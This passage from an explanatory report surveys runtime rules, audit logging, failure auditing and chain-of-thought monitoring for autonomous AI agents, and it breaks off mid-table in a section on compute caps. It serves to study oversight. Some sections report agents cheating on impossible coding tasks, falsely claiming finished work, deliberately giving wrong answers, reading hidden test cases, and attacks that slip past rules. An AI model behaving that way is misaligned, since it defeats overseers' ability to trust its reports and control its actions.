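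### Pass, steer or block

Based on the combined score, the engine lets the step pass, steers the agent or blocks the step. Steering means pausing the run to add a hint to the agent's context, ask a person for approval or alert someone responsible. Blocking ends the task as a failure. The organisation chooses the thresholds. Blocking every step would prevent all violations but leave every task unfinished, so the aim is to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping expected violations within a chosen limit.

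If steering starts at 0.3 and blocking at 0.7, the engine pauses the download, which scores 0.316, although each of the three policies alone would have let it pass. If the violations overlapped completely, the correct score would be 0.2 and the pause would be unnecessary. The independence assumption alone can therefore determine whether the engine interrupts the agent.

Kaptein and colleagues also suggest a policy on path length, with a score that rises linearly with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. With a maximum of 200 steps and the same thresholds, the engine would start pausing the agent at step 60 and stop it at step 140. A plain limit of 200 steps is easier to understand and doesn't present a run's length as a probability of wrongdoing.

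### A running summary

Examining the full history before every step would get slower as the run went on. The engine can instead keep a short summary, called a state vector, and update it after each step. Kaptein and colleagues give the highest sensitivity of any data accessed, whether a person has approved the work, and the step count as typical entries. For the program search, the summary might be:

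- Hidden cases read: no
- Approvals: none
- Steps taken: 41
- Deepest version: 6 edits from the original
- Approaches started: 3

If the agent reads the hidden cases, the summary's first entry changes permanently to "yes", and the engine refuses every later submission without having to search the history. The summary is enough as long as it includes every fact that the policies use. A policy that the operator adds during a run may need a fact that the summary left out.

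Steps must also reach the engine at the right level of detail. If an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the engine may receive only "run script", whatever the script does. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in a closed environment that presents each system call to the engine as a separate step. Narrow tools also help, because a tool that submits one candidate is easier to govern than a general command line.

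### Languages for writing the rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The rule about hidden cases could look like this:

```
rule @no_submission_after_reading
trigger
    submit
check
    has_read_hidden_cases
enforce
    stop
end
```

Before the agent submits, AgentSpec runs the check on the agent's steps so far and ends the run if it returns true. A rule can also prompt the user to inspect the step, substitute another action, or make the model reconsider its plan. Loading the rules and running the checks took a few milliseconds, while the coding agent's average run took 25 seconds.

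Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a Google system, instead describe every sequence that the agent may follow. In their notation, a plus sign means "or", a star means "any number of times" and a dot means "then". The same rule becomes

`(edit + test + submit)* . (edit + test + read_hidden)*`

The agent can submit any number of times until it first reads the hidden cases. After that, it can only edit, test and read. Sapien turns the expression into an automaton, a diagram of states with permitted moves between them, and tracks which states the run could be in. It also stores the results of earlier steps, so a policy can require that a refund go to someone listed in the transactions the agent has just read.

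A model writes each Sapien policy before the run, using the user's request and the tools' documentation. It doesn't see web pages or emails at that point, so text in them can't influence the policy. The user doesn't have to write any rules, but the quality of the policy depends on how well the model guesses what the task will need.

### Approval points

Kaptein and colleagues treat a person's approval as a step in the path. A policy can return 1 for a risky step if the path contains no approval, and 0 if it does. The operator has to choose which steps need approval. If the agent makes 20 tool calls for each of its 100 submissions, nobody can review all 2,000 calls carefully, and a reviewer under time pressure may approve everything. Requiring approval only before the agent installs software or changes test data might reduce this to a handful of requests.

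An approval also needs limits on what it covers and how long it lasts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a logic that can express both limits. In a demonstration on logs that they wrote themselves, a rule allowed an agent to export data 12 hours after the user consented but rejected the same export after 48 hours. Similarly, permission to change a test file could apply only to that file and expire after a day.

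An approval rule also requires someone who can answer during the run. In an unattended overnight search, it may leave the agent waiting until morning. Kekatos and colleagues searched 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and found no approvals, because the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone. In τ-bench, where agents hold customer-service conversations, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

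### Checking each step and reviewing the sequence

A rule checked before each step can prevent a violation that a review of the finished log would only find afterward. Operators who use another company's agent service may only be able to review logs, because the service may not let them intercept steps. Even a check during the run may come late. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks against five general rules, such as one that requires approval before any payment. At least one rule fired before the final harmful step in 52% of the attacks. In another 18%, a rule fired only at that step, and in 30% no rule fired.

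A rule finds only the sequences that someone has described, whereas a reviewer of the whole run can consider what the steps are leading to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added a monitor to an internal model that can work alone for very long periods, because each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence produces an outcome that nobody would have approved. The monitor checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm.

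OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI doesn't report a detection or false-alarm rate. However, it describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often, so false alarms were probably common enough to be a nuisance.

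Reviewing the whole sequence of steps can also catch risk that builds up slowly. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 2% chance of violating a policy. Every step is well below a threshold of 0.3, but if the chances are independent, the run has an 87% chance of at least one violation. Kaptein and colleagues measure the risk of a finished task by the score at its last step, which would miss the accumulated risk unless a policy kept a running total.

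Rules take less compute to run and give the same answer every time, so they suit sequences the operator can specify in advance, such as reading the hidden cases and then submitting. A monitor is more useful for sequences nobody thought to forbid.

### False alarms and lost tasks

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before opening their order. If the model proposes a step that breaks a rule, Agent-C makes it generate another. The table compares how much this and other systems hinder ordinary work.

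| Study | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Safe tasks for a robot agent | Completed tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Tiffany and colleagues | 97 short AgentDojo tasks, four models | 1 to 5 fewer tasks completed |
| Tiffany and colleagues | 108 longer tasks, one model | Success rate within 4% of an agent without rules |
| Kamath and colleagues | Customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% |
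| Kekatos and colleagues | 123 harmless AgentDojo runs | At least one of five general rules fired in 29.3% |

Agent-C raised rule compliance from 77.4% to 100%. Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent also obeys the rules, so part of the gain in success may come from tasks the agent was already completing by breaking the rules.

The figure in the last row is high because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval before a payment fires on every payment. A more specific rule, which fires only if the payee hasn't appeared in the account's records, cut false alarms on the banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also caught fewer successful attacks (70.0% instead of 79.2%). The false-alarm rates are rough because this comparison included only 25 harmless runs.

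After a false alarm, the agent may still find another way to complete the task. On the longer tasks, Sapien blocked about two steps per task, and the agent resolved 84% of these blocks within one retry. On the short tasks, Sapien blocked far fewer steps, but the agent took an allowed step after only 17 of the 54 refusals. Most of those refusals blocked the one action the task required, such as sending a particular email, so the agent had no alternative.

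Rules can also add waiting time. The longer tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, mainly because a model had to write each policy first.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 programs in tests of a coding agent, and that the researchers judged 58 of these harmless after inspecting them. Every program came from an instruction designed to be risky, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in ordinary work.

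### Objections to rules about steps

Nobody can list in advance every step a capable agent might think of. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples, some of the rules protected the files named in the examples but missed similar ones. Kekatos and colleagues tested their five rules on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from ordinary-looking steps. In 136 of the attacks, the final harmful action fell outside the categories the rules covered.

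An operator can list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The harness then refuses any step that isn't listed, or pauses it for approval, so nobody has to recognise the danger beforehand. Sapien can also leave part of a policy blank and fill it in during the run. If a user asks an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list, Sapien first permits it only to fetch the list, then writes the rest of the policy from what the list contains. An open research problem has no such list of tasks from which to write the policy.

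A list of permitted steps may, however, exclude the best solution. Some Sapien tasks failed because the policy left out a tool the agent needed to read data, or required a hotel's name in a slightly different form from the database's. One of o1's rules, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, even to water a plant. The measured losses probably understate the problem for open-ended searches, because benchmark tasks have known solutions and a policy writer can guess most of the steps. An agent searching for the fastest version of a program, for example, might need a measuring tool that nobody thought to list.

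Operators can reduce this loss by restricting what the agent may access or change while leaving its methods open. For example, a ban on submitting after reading the hidden cases still allows every honest way to make the program faster. More precise rules can also be more permissive. On the longer tasks, agents completed more work under Sapien than under a plain list of permitted tools. The model that wrote those lists often withheld a sensitive tool entirely, while Sapien could allow it under conditions. Sapien still ruled out 65% of the attacks that a completely hijacked agent might attempt, compared with 32% for the plain lists. Limits on depth and branches are harder to justify this way because they restrict the search itself.

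An agent may also follow a rule without serving its purpose. If the rule requires a test before each submission, the agent could satisfy it with a test that checks nothing. A better rule sets conditions on the result of the required step. In Agent-C's customer-service example, the agent must have successfully looked up a customer, and that customer must own the order. For the program search, the harness could require that its own tests have passed on the exact version the agent is submitting.

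Some conditions depend on meaning, which a rule about steps can't check. Sapien can use another model to check a narrow condition, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document, but that model can make mistakes. More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message that the agent was allowed to write. A principal therefore still has to check the finished work. For a program, test cases that the agent has never seen do part of this checking, which is a good reason to keep them hidden.

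## Predictability and audit

Test cases that the agent has never seen can show whether its program works, but not how the agent arrived at the program or how much compute the next run will use. Principals who ask for a predictable or auditable agent usually want some of that information, though "predictable" and "auditable" cover several different properties.

### Four separate properties

A run's compute use is predictable if the principal can estimate it beforehand within a narrow range. Its path is predictable if the principal can say beforehand which kinds of steps the agent will take and in what order. The run is reproducible if repeating it from the same inputs gives the same steps and result. It is auditable if an outsider can later work out what happened and whether the agent broke a rule.

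A system can have any one of these without the other three. The table shows this for a run that tries to speed up a slow program.

| Only property | How the operator sets up the run | Why the other three are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable cost | The agent works freely until it has used 2 million tokens, and the harness keeps only the best program | The agent could try anything, a second run would differ, and nobody kept a log |
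| Predictable path | The harness repeats "propose, test, submit" 100 times, with no limit on thinking and no log | Thinking time varies, and the model writes different programs each time |
| Reproducible run | A free agent uses an open model on the operator's own machine, with fixed random seeds but no cap or log | Nobody knew the cost or path before the first run, and an outsider has nothing to examine |
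| Judgeable record | A free agent has no cap, but the harness saves every step in a signed log | Nobody could have forecast the run, and a second one would go differently |

Someone who can reproduce a run can get a record of it by running it again with logging turned on. But reproducibility is easy to lose, because a hosted model's output is usually partly random, its provider may update it, and a web search may later return different pages. An auditor can still replay a saved run by feeding the model's recorded outputs back through the harness and checking that each one produces the recorded test result. This confirms what happened in the run, but not whether the model would produce the same outputs again.

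A cap guarantees a maximum cost, but the actual cost can be far lower. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same two web tools and the same harness. The average length of the failed runs they studied ranged from 24,400 tokens for one model to 118,300 for another. An operator can therefore infer little about the likely cost from the harness alone.

### What an auditor has to establish

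Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an audit needs from a record. In their main example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the recipient complains the next day that it disclosed private information. They write the auditor's verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ is the context in which the agent took it, $\nu$ is the finding (the agent complied with a stated policy or violated it), $r$ is whoever or whatever was responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection against tampering with the record. Each part requires a different property of the system:

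- **Action recoverability.** The log includes every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for a database query is of little use without the query and its result.
- **Lifecycle coverage.** The log includes retries, approvals and handovers. In the example, the agent may have tried to send a different email, run into a policy check, changed the text and then obtained a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell this from an ordinary first attempt.
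- **Policy checkability.** The log has the information needed to decide whether the agent followed each rule.
- **Responsibility attribution.** The auditor can follow the chain from the user through the agent and its helpers to the tool that acted.
- **Evidence integrity.** Nobody could have changed the log unnoticed. The weakest logs have no protection. Stronger ones only allow additions, or link each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint. The strongest also carry digital signatures, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the operator.

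Under policy checkability, an auditor may find compliance, find a violation, or be unable to decide. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from submitting anything after it reads the hidden test cases. If the log shows that the agent ran a script but not which files the script opened, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. More entries without that field wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues give a simple proof that this holds in general. In practice, it means the operator has to know the rules before deciding what to log.

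The researchers' evidence that most agent systems fall short is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them rated critical. Poor security makes a trustworthy log less likely, but the researchers didn't try to audit any runs of these projects.

There is better evidence that good logging is practical. The Aegis gateway checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, linked record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about 17 seconds over 2,000 calls. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, its records are more reliable about which agent acted than about who delegated the work.

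Recovering a record after a run is much harder than keeping one during it. One method hides statistical signals in the wording of each agent's output, so that an auditor with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a test that stripped out all agent identifiers, it named the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time. The operator has to set up the method before the run, and it can't show whether anyone broke a rule.

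### Whether a fixed search is easier to audit

The five conditions apply differently to a tree search that follows a fixed formula and an agent that plans its own search.

| Condition | Fixed tree search | Agent that plans its own search |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Few kinds of step, nearly all carried out by the harness | Many kinds of step, and one script can contain several actions |
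| Lifecycle coverage | Rounds and parent versions are part of the procedure | The harness has to mark retries, restarts and abandoned approaches |
| Policy checkability | The model has no tools, so it can't break many of the rules | The log needs the right fields, such as which files the agent read |
| Responsibility attribution | The designer's formula picked the starting version and the model wrote the code | The model did both, perhaps through helpers |
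| Evidence integrity | The model can't reach the log | The same, if the log is outside the agent's container |

An auditor with the scores, the counts and the constant can recompute every selection in the tree search. If an agent makes these selections itself, the auditor has only the agent's written reasons and no formula to check them against.

But the model still writes all 100 programs in the tree search, and checking the formula doesn't show what they contain. The faulty signal-processing scorer that Farahbakhsh and colleagues found would have misled a tree search too. The search would have recorded the undeserved high score and favoured the branch that produced it, following the formula correctly at every step but still choosing a worthless program. Someone has to read the code or examine the scorer to find the fault, whichever kind of search produced the program.

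An agent that directs its own search may also leave more evidence than a model that only proposes programs in a fixed search, which may leave nothing except the programs. This evidence can include the lessons in AgentDiscover's database or the links in an artifact graph. However, the agent writes its own notes, so the auditor should check them against the tool results.

*Explicit Cognitive Allocation* (Manzanilla-Granados, Navarrete-Cazales and colleagues, 2025) argues that separating a model's work into fixed stages of framing, evidence gathering, choice of methods and synthesis makes it easier to audit, although it can use more tokens. The paper's tests compared the structure and content of answers to questions about agriculture, but didn't measure whether auditors found more mistakes. A fixed procedure makes it easier to audit how a search moved from one version of a program to the next,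 but helps much less in judging whether the winning program is legitimate.

### Finding the mistake in a long search

Liang and colleagues tested how well models can audit long runs. They started with 3,500 runs in which agents searched the web to answer difficult questions. The agents gave a wrong answer in 1,674 of these runs. Annotators discarded about a quarter of the failed runs, for instance because the question was flawed or no single step was to blame. For each of the remaining 1,243, an annotator marked the earliest decision that established the failure, chose one of six causes and wrote a repair. These runs averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, and about three-quarters of the tokens were text returned by the tools.

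The auditing model receives the question, the wrong answer and the full record of the run, but not the correct answer or access to the web. It has to identify the step and the cause and propose a repair. SearchAuditor, the researchers' own system, does this in three stages:

1. **Audit from three directions.** One audit reads the run as a whole. Another starts from the parts of the question that the evidence doesn't support and works backwards. The third plans what the question required, then follows the run forwards.
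2. **Settle disagreements.** Another call compares the three reports with the original messages around each suspected step, then chooses a step and a cause.
3. **Write the repair.** A final call describes what the agent should have done from that step onwards.

The table compares SearchAuditor with two simpler methods, all using GPT-5.5. The researchers measured tokens and time on a sample of 100 runs.

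| | One call over the whole run | Checking step by step | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step found | 38.3% | 31.3% | 44.9% |
| Right cause, and a step close enough | 32.9% | 27.0% | 38.1% |
| Adequate repair as well | 26.6% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Input tokens per audit | 68,900 | 858,800 | 275,600 |
| Time per audit | 39 seconds | 326 seconds | 214 seconds |

SearchAuditor passed 5.7 percentage points more cases than a single call and used four times as many input tokens. Checking step by step used the most tokens and did worst, so using more tokens doesn't necessarily make an audit better. How SearchAuditor divides the work seems to matter more. On a subset of 300 runs, it passed 31.7% of cases, but only 27.3% when all three audits used the same general method.

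An operator would face a harder problem than the auditing models did in this test. The models knew that every run had failed, and the annotators had kept only failures that someone could explain from the record. All the agents also used open models with visible reasoning. However, only one person labelled each run, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

The diagnoses had some practical value. Liang and colleagues restarted 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6, on a separate set of questions, from the step SearchAuditor had identified in each, with its repair added as an instruction. This corrected 17.4% of them, while restarting from the beginning corrected 9.4%. The comparison somewhat favours SearchAuditor, because its audits used extra compute that the fresh attempts didn't have.

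A bigger search budget may also change which mistakes an auditor has to look for. Among the eight models, those that made more tool calls had failures caused less often by missed sources and more often by mishandled evidence or ignored parts of the question. Eight models are too few to establish the cause, but if the pattern holds, auditors of longer searches will have more to read and subtler mistakes to find.

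### Tracing one action to its grounds

An auditor may also need to explain an action in a run that succeeded. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that one action can have several grounds. An airline's agent may cancel a booking because of a company policy and the customer's confirmation, but take the booking number from the customer's first message. Similarly, someone auditing version 57 of a program might ask why the agent submitted it or where one number in the code came from, and the two answers may be in different parts of the log.

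The method doesn't need access to the model that acted. Small open models process the history and compare the real action with an alternative that leaves out whatever the auditor is asking about. The method measures how strongly each earlier passage shifts a small model toward one or the other, gives extra weight to passages related to the question, and ranks the steps. If three small models produce the same most likely source, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another model selects from their leading candidates.

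The researchers built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about policies, the origins of details, failures and unsafe behaviour. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, their system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best commercial model they tried. It recovered the exact set of intermediate steps for only about 30% of questions, about the same as Claude. At 7.4 seconds per question, asking one about each of 2,000 tool calls would take about four hours, and probably longer with a long history.

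Liu and colleagues say that the method traces an action through the visible history and doesn't identify what inside the model caused it. A passage can contain a good reason for an action without having caused the model to take it. The auditor can therefore use the result to check whether a policy supported the action, but not to prove why the model took it.

### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

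Giving an agent more room to think also affects how predictable its results are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make the same mistake every time or different mistakes in repeated attempts. They divide error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

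Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose an agent's programs pass a test in a share $p$ of repeated runs. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the average squared error, is then $p$. It is 0 for an agent that always fails, 0.5 for one that fails half the time, and 0.9 for one that fails once in ten runs. The last agent is the most reliable of the three, although 90% of its error is variance.

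An error of this kind is easy to miss in testing. If a fault appears in one run in ten, there is a 35% chance that it will not appear in any of ten trial runs.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that prompted longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder. To separate the two effects, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. The same was true of software repairs in which the agent took more actions.

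Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible because the models thought longer for different reasons. A model that thinks for unusually long at a fixed setting may be having trouble with that attempt, whereas an operator who raises the setting gives the model more opportunity to check its work and recover from mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think better error correction is the likely explanation, but they couldn't test it because the companies don't publish how these budgets work.

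An operator can therefore treat an unusually long attempt as a warning sign, but this doesn't mean that a lower budget would make the agent more consistent. The tests used models from 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

Combining several attempts also reduces random error. Averaging $E$ answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to $1/E$, so four answers cut it to a quarter but used four times the compute. Averaging did not remove consistent mistakes. It also does not work for programs or for irreversible actions such as sending an email. But a principal with a reliable scorer can run four separate searches and keep the best program, which makes variation between runs useful.

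### How reasoning effort affects oversight

People can supervise an agent better if they can follow its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) assesses a chain of thought for legibility, meaning that a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning that it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures instead whether a second model, the monitor, can correctly judge some property of the agent's behaviour. In one of its 13 evaluations, the agent receives coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. If its program passes the tests, it must have cheated, and the question is whether the monitor can tell. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on this work, give the score as

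$$\text{monitorability} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that always raises the alarm scores 0.

Monitorability generally rose as agents reasoned for longer, and it was generally quite low when the reasoning was short or the monitor saw only actions. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the tool calls and final answers. Some misbehaviour also needs little reasoning. Given broken tools, some agents falsely claimed to have finished the task without any sign of this in their chain of thought.

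An operator can also get more visible reasoning by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a larger one at low effort. OpenAI found that this could make the agent much easier to monitor with only a small loss of capability. OpenAI calls the extra inference compute this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

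Later work has mostly refined the measurements. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort and corrects an earlier finding. On a test of whether the model deliberately gave wrong answers, monitorability had seemed to fall late in one training run because the researchers were counting accidental errors as deliberate ones. By then the model had largely stopped giving wrong answers on purpose. The researchers now use one part of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and a separate part to measure monitorability. In tests on open models, OpenAI also found that longer thinking made models less able to control their own chains of thought, which may make it harder for them to hide something from a monitor.

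Outside auditors may not be able to use any of this, because some providers share only summaries of their models' reasoning. Guan and colleagues left the Claude 4 and recent Gemini models out of their comparison for this reason. Auditors of an agent built on such a model have to rely mainly on its actions and final answers.

The findings about longer reasoning and longer searches seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things:

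| What increased | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning at a fixed setting (Hägele and colleagues) | How much of the error changes between attempts | More |
| Reasoning budget (Hägele and colleagues) | The same | Slightly less, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Reasoning effort (OpenAI) | Whether a monitor can judge one run correctly | Easier |
| Tool calls per failed run (Liang and colleagues) | The kind of mistake | Fewer missed sources, more mishandled evidence |

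An agent's run can be easy to judge afterwards even if it was hard to predict. Checking a run for cheating is also simpler than finding the earliest mistake among 73 messages, so an auditor may be unable to explain an honest failure even when monitorability is high.

### What logging can repair

A log records what an agent has already done, so it can't make the current run more predictable. Logs from many earlier runs can help an operator forecast the cost of the next one, but only while the model, the settings and the kind of task stay roughly the same. The table shows what an operator loses by granting each freedom and how much of it a log can restore.

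| Freedom given to the agent | What it weakens | What logging can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next step | Predictable path | A record of each choice and its stated reason | The path is still unknown beforehand |
| Choose how much to spend on a step | Predictable cost per step and number of attempts | The actual cost of each step | Only a cap can guarantee a maximum |
| Stop early | Predictable cost and finishing time | The reason for stopping and the unspent budget | Nobody knows what further work would have found |
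| Write and run its own scripts | Judgeable record | The scripts, the files they opened and their effects | Anything that happened outside the logged environment |
| Start helpers | Predictable cost and judgeable record | Who delegated what to whom | A joint mistake may have no single culprit |
| Search the live web | Reproducible run | Saved copies of the pages | A new search may return something else |
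| Raise its own budget | Predictable cost | When and why the budget grew | There was no fixed maximum |
| Edit the log | Judgeable record | Nothing, if the only copy is within the agent's reach | The operator has to keep the log elsewhere |

Taking away these freedoms wouldn't make the run fully reproducible, because a fixed tree search can also vary between runs if its model produces different programs each time. Operators can improve reproducibility in either design by saving the model version, random seeds, files and tool results, as far as the provider allows. They can also set rules that limit which sequences of steps an agent may take, without prescribing a single sequence.

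Agent-directed search depends most on the agent's freedom to choose its next step, and the main effect of that freedom is to make the search path less predictable. A principal who mainly needs to limit spending and keep a good record can therefore allow it, with a hard cap and a log that the agent cannot alter, but a principal who has to approve the exact procedure in advance cannot.

### The compute an audit uses

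How much an audit costs relative to the run depends on which tokens the principal counts. SearchAuditor reads about 276,000 tokens to audit runs that average 65,000 tokens, or about four times as many. But the agent's harness normally resends the history with every call. If the history grew evenly over about 37 calls, the agent would have processed roughly 1.2 million input tokens, more than four times as many as the audit. For a fair comparison, the principal should count resent tokens on both sides and use the prices of the models involved.

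Checking a run before it ends could save compute. In the failed runs that Liang and colleagues studied, 47.1% of the tokens the agents generated came after the decisive error. Suppose an auditor reads the first half of an average run once, which takes about 33,000 tokens, and the second half would process another 900,000. If 40% of runs have already gone wrong by then and the auditor catches half of those, stopping them saves an average of 180,000 tokens per run. If it also stops 10% of the good runs, each must restart and loses the 300,000 tokens its first half processed, an average loss of 18,000 tokens across all runs. After subtracting that loss and the 33,000 tokens the auditor reads, the check would save about 129,000 tokens per run.

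The result depends on those assumed rates, and Liang and colleagues didn't measure how well an auditor can spot a failing run halfway through. If the auditor caught only a tenth of the failing runs, the same check would use more compute than it saved. Before letting an auditor stop runs automatically, an operator should measure how often it misses failing runs and how often it flags sound ones.

Operators can also reserve the more compute-intensive checks for runs that look suspicious. OpenAI found that asking an agent follow-up questions after a run, such as whether it had used a hint, made it easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. The improvement was smaller when the monitor had the agent's answers but not its reasoning about them. Monitors also generally performed better when they reasoned for longer, and the gain was larger when they had access to the agent's chain of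 thought.

The principal should set aside compute for auditing before the run starts and keep it separate from the agent's budget. Otherwise the agent could use up the compute needed to audit it. Longer runs also take more compute to audit, so an agent that decides how long to work partly decides how much compute its principal needs for the audit.

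## How much discretion to grant, and who should set it

An agent often knows more than the principal about what a run needs, which is an argument for giving it discretion. But the principal pays for the run, and for any audit of it, so there is also an argument for having someone else limit the agent.

### The argument for discretion

1. The agent knows the state of the search best.
2. It uses that knowledge well.
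3. Its mistakes are cheap.

If all three premises are true, anyone who overrules the agent will usually make the search worse.

An agent that has spent an hour trying to speed up a program has read the code, seen which changes failed and often found out why. It couldn't fit all of that into a status report. But the operator may know things that a single run doesn't reveal. Suppose the operator's logs show that 95% of successful runs on similar programs took 60 attempts or fewer. An agent at attempt 70 needs that figure to decide whether to continue, but can't get it from its own history. The principal also knows best what a faster program is worth. The operator can give the agent both pieces of information, so the agent's lack of them is as much a reason to inform it as to overrule it.

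Agents that chose their own next step mostly did at least as well as fixed search rules, but agents forecast their own running time badly and often chose the wrong kind of help when stuck. An agent's choice of what to try next is therefore much safer to trust than its estimate of how much compute the whole task deserves.

Mistakes also vary in how much harm they do. If the agent has 2 million tokens for 100 attempts, one bad attempt uses about 20,000. A bad decision to double the budget uses another 2 million, a hundred times as much. Some steps use few tokens but do lasting harm, such as deleting a file that has no backup. For ordinary attempts, though, a hard cap makes the third premise more plausible, because it limits how many tokens a series of mistakes can waste. An outside limit can therefore be a reason to give the agent more freedom within it.

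### The argument for an outside limit

1. The agent does not bear the cost of the compute.
2. Its aims may differ from the principal's.
3. Other people have to plan around the run and answer for its result.

Agents don't pay for their tokens, but this alone doesn't justify a limit. An employee who books travel on the company's account doesn't pay either, but may still choose the cheaper train. The case for a limit depends on whether the agent uses tokens as if it were paying the principal's price for them.

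It is less certain that agents' aims differ from their principals', since reported cases of agents exceeding limits have several possible explanations. But a principal has to set the limit before knowing what the agent will do, so a serious possibility that their aims differ justifies some protection. The person who sets the limit may also have aims that differ from the company's. For example, a manager who has to stay within a quarterly budget might set a cap too low for the company's good.

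The principal would still need to plan even if the agent had perfect judgement and exactly the same aims. Suppose a company runs 50 agents on one account with 100 million tokens a month. Each agent might be right that its task deserves 3 million tokens, but together they would use 150 million. No agent can see this from its own run. Someone also has to explain the bill and answer for any harm the agent does. These are good reasons for a known maximum and a reliable record, but they don't justify a particularly low maximum or control over every step.

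### Comparing a cap, a fixed amount and full freedom

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1977, when Bengt Holmström introduced what is now called the delegation problem. A principal leaves a decision to a better-informed but biased agent, and can control only which options the agent may choose from. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the trade-off for the principal, who can benefit from the agent's information only by granting discretion that the agent can use to favour itself.

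In the standard case, the right amount of compute for a task is $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows $\theta$ but wants $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias. The principal knows $b$ but not $\theta$, and loses $(d - \theta)^2$ if the run uses amount $d$. If 1 stands for 2 million tokens, a bias of 0.3 means the agent always wants 600,000 tokens more than the right amount.

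With full freedom, the agent always uses 0.3 too much, so the expected loss is $0.3^2 = 0.090$. The best fixed amount is 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of $\theta$, which is $1/12$, or 0.083. With a cap $c$, the agent uses $\theta + b$ if that is below the cap, and $c$ otherwise. The expected loss is then

$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3 + (1-c)^3}{3}.$$

The first term covers tasks where the agent gets the amount it wants, and the second covers tasks where it reaches the cap. The loss is smallest when $c = 1 - b$. For a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, or 1.4 million tokens. Tasks that deserve less than 0.4, where the agent gets what it wants, contribute $0.4 \times 0.09 = 0.036$ to the expected loss, and the capped tasks contribute 0.018, for a total of 0.054.

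The cap of 0.7 applies to tasks that deserve between 0.4 and 1, and the average of those amounts is 0.7. A higher cap would give these tasks too much on average, and a lower one would give them too little. Ball and Gao state the condition more generally. If the agent first reaches the cap at $\hat\theta$, the best cap satisfies

$$\hat\theta + b = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \theta \ge \hat\theta].$$

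| Bias $b$ | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
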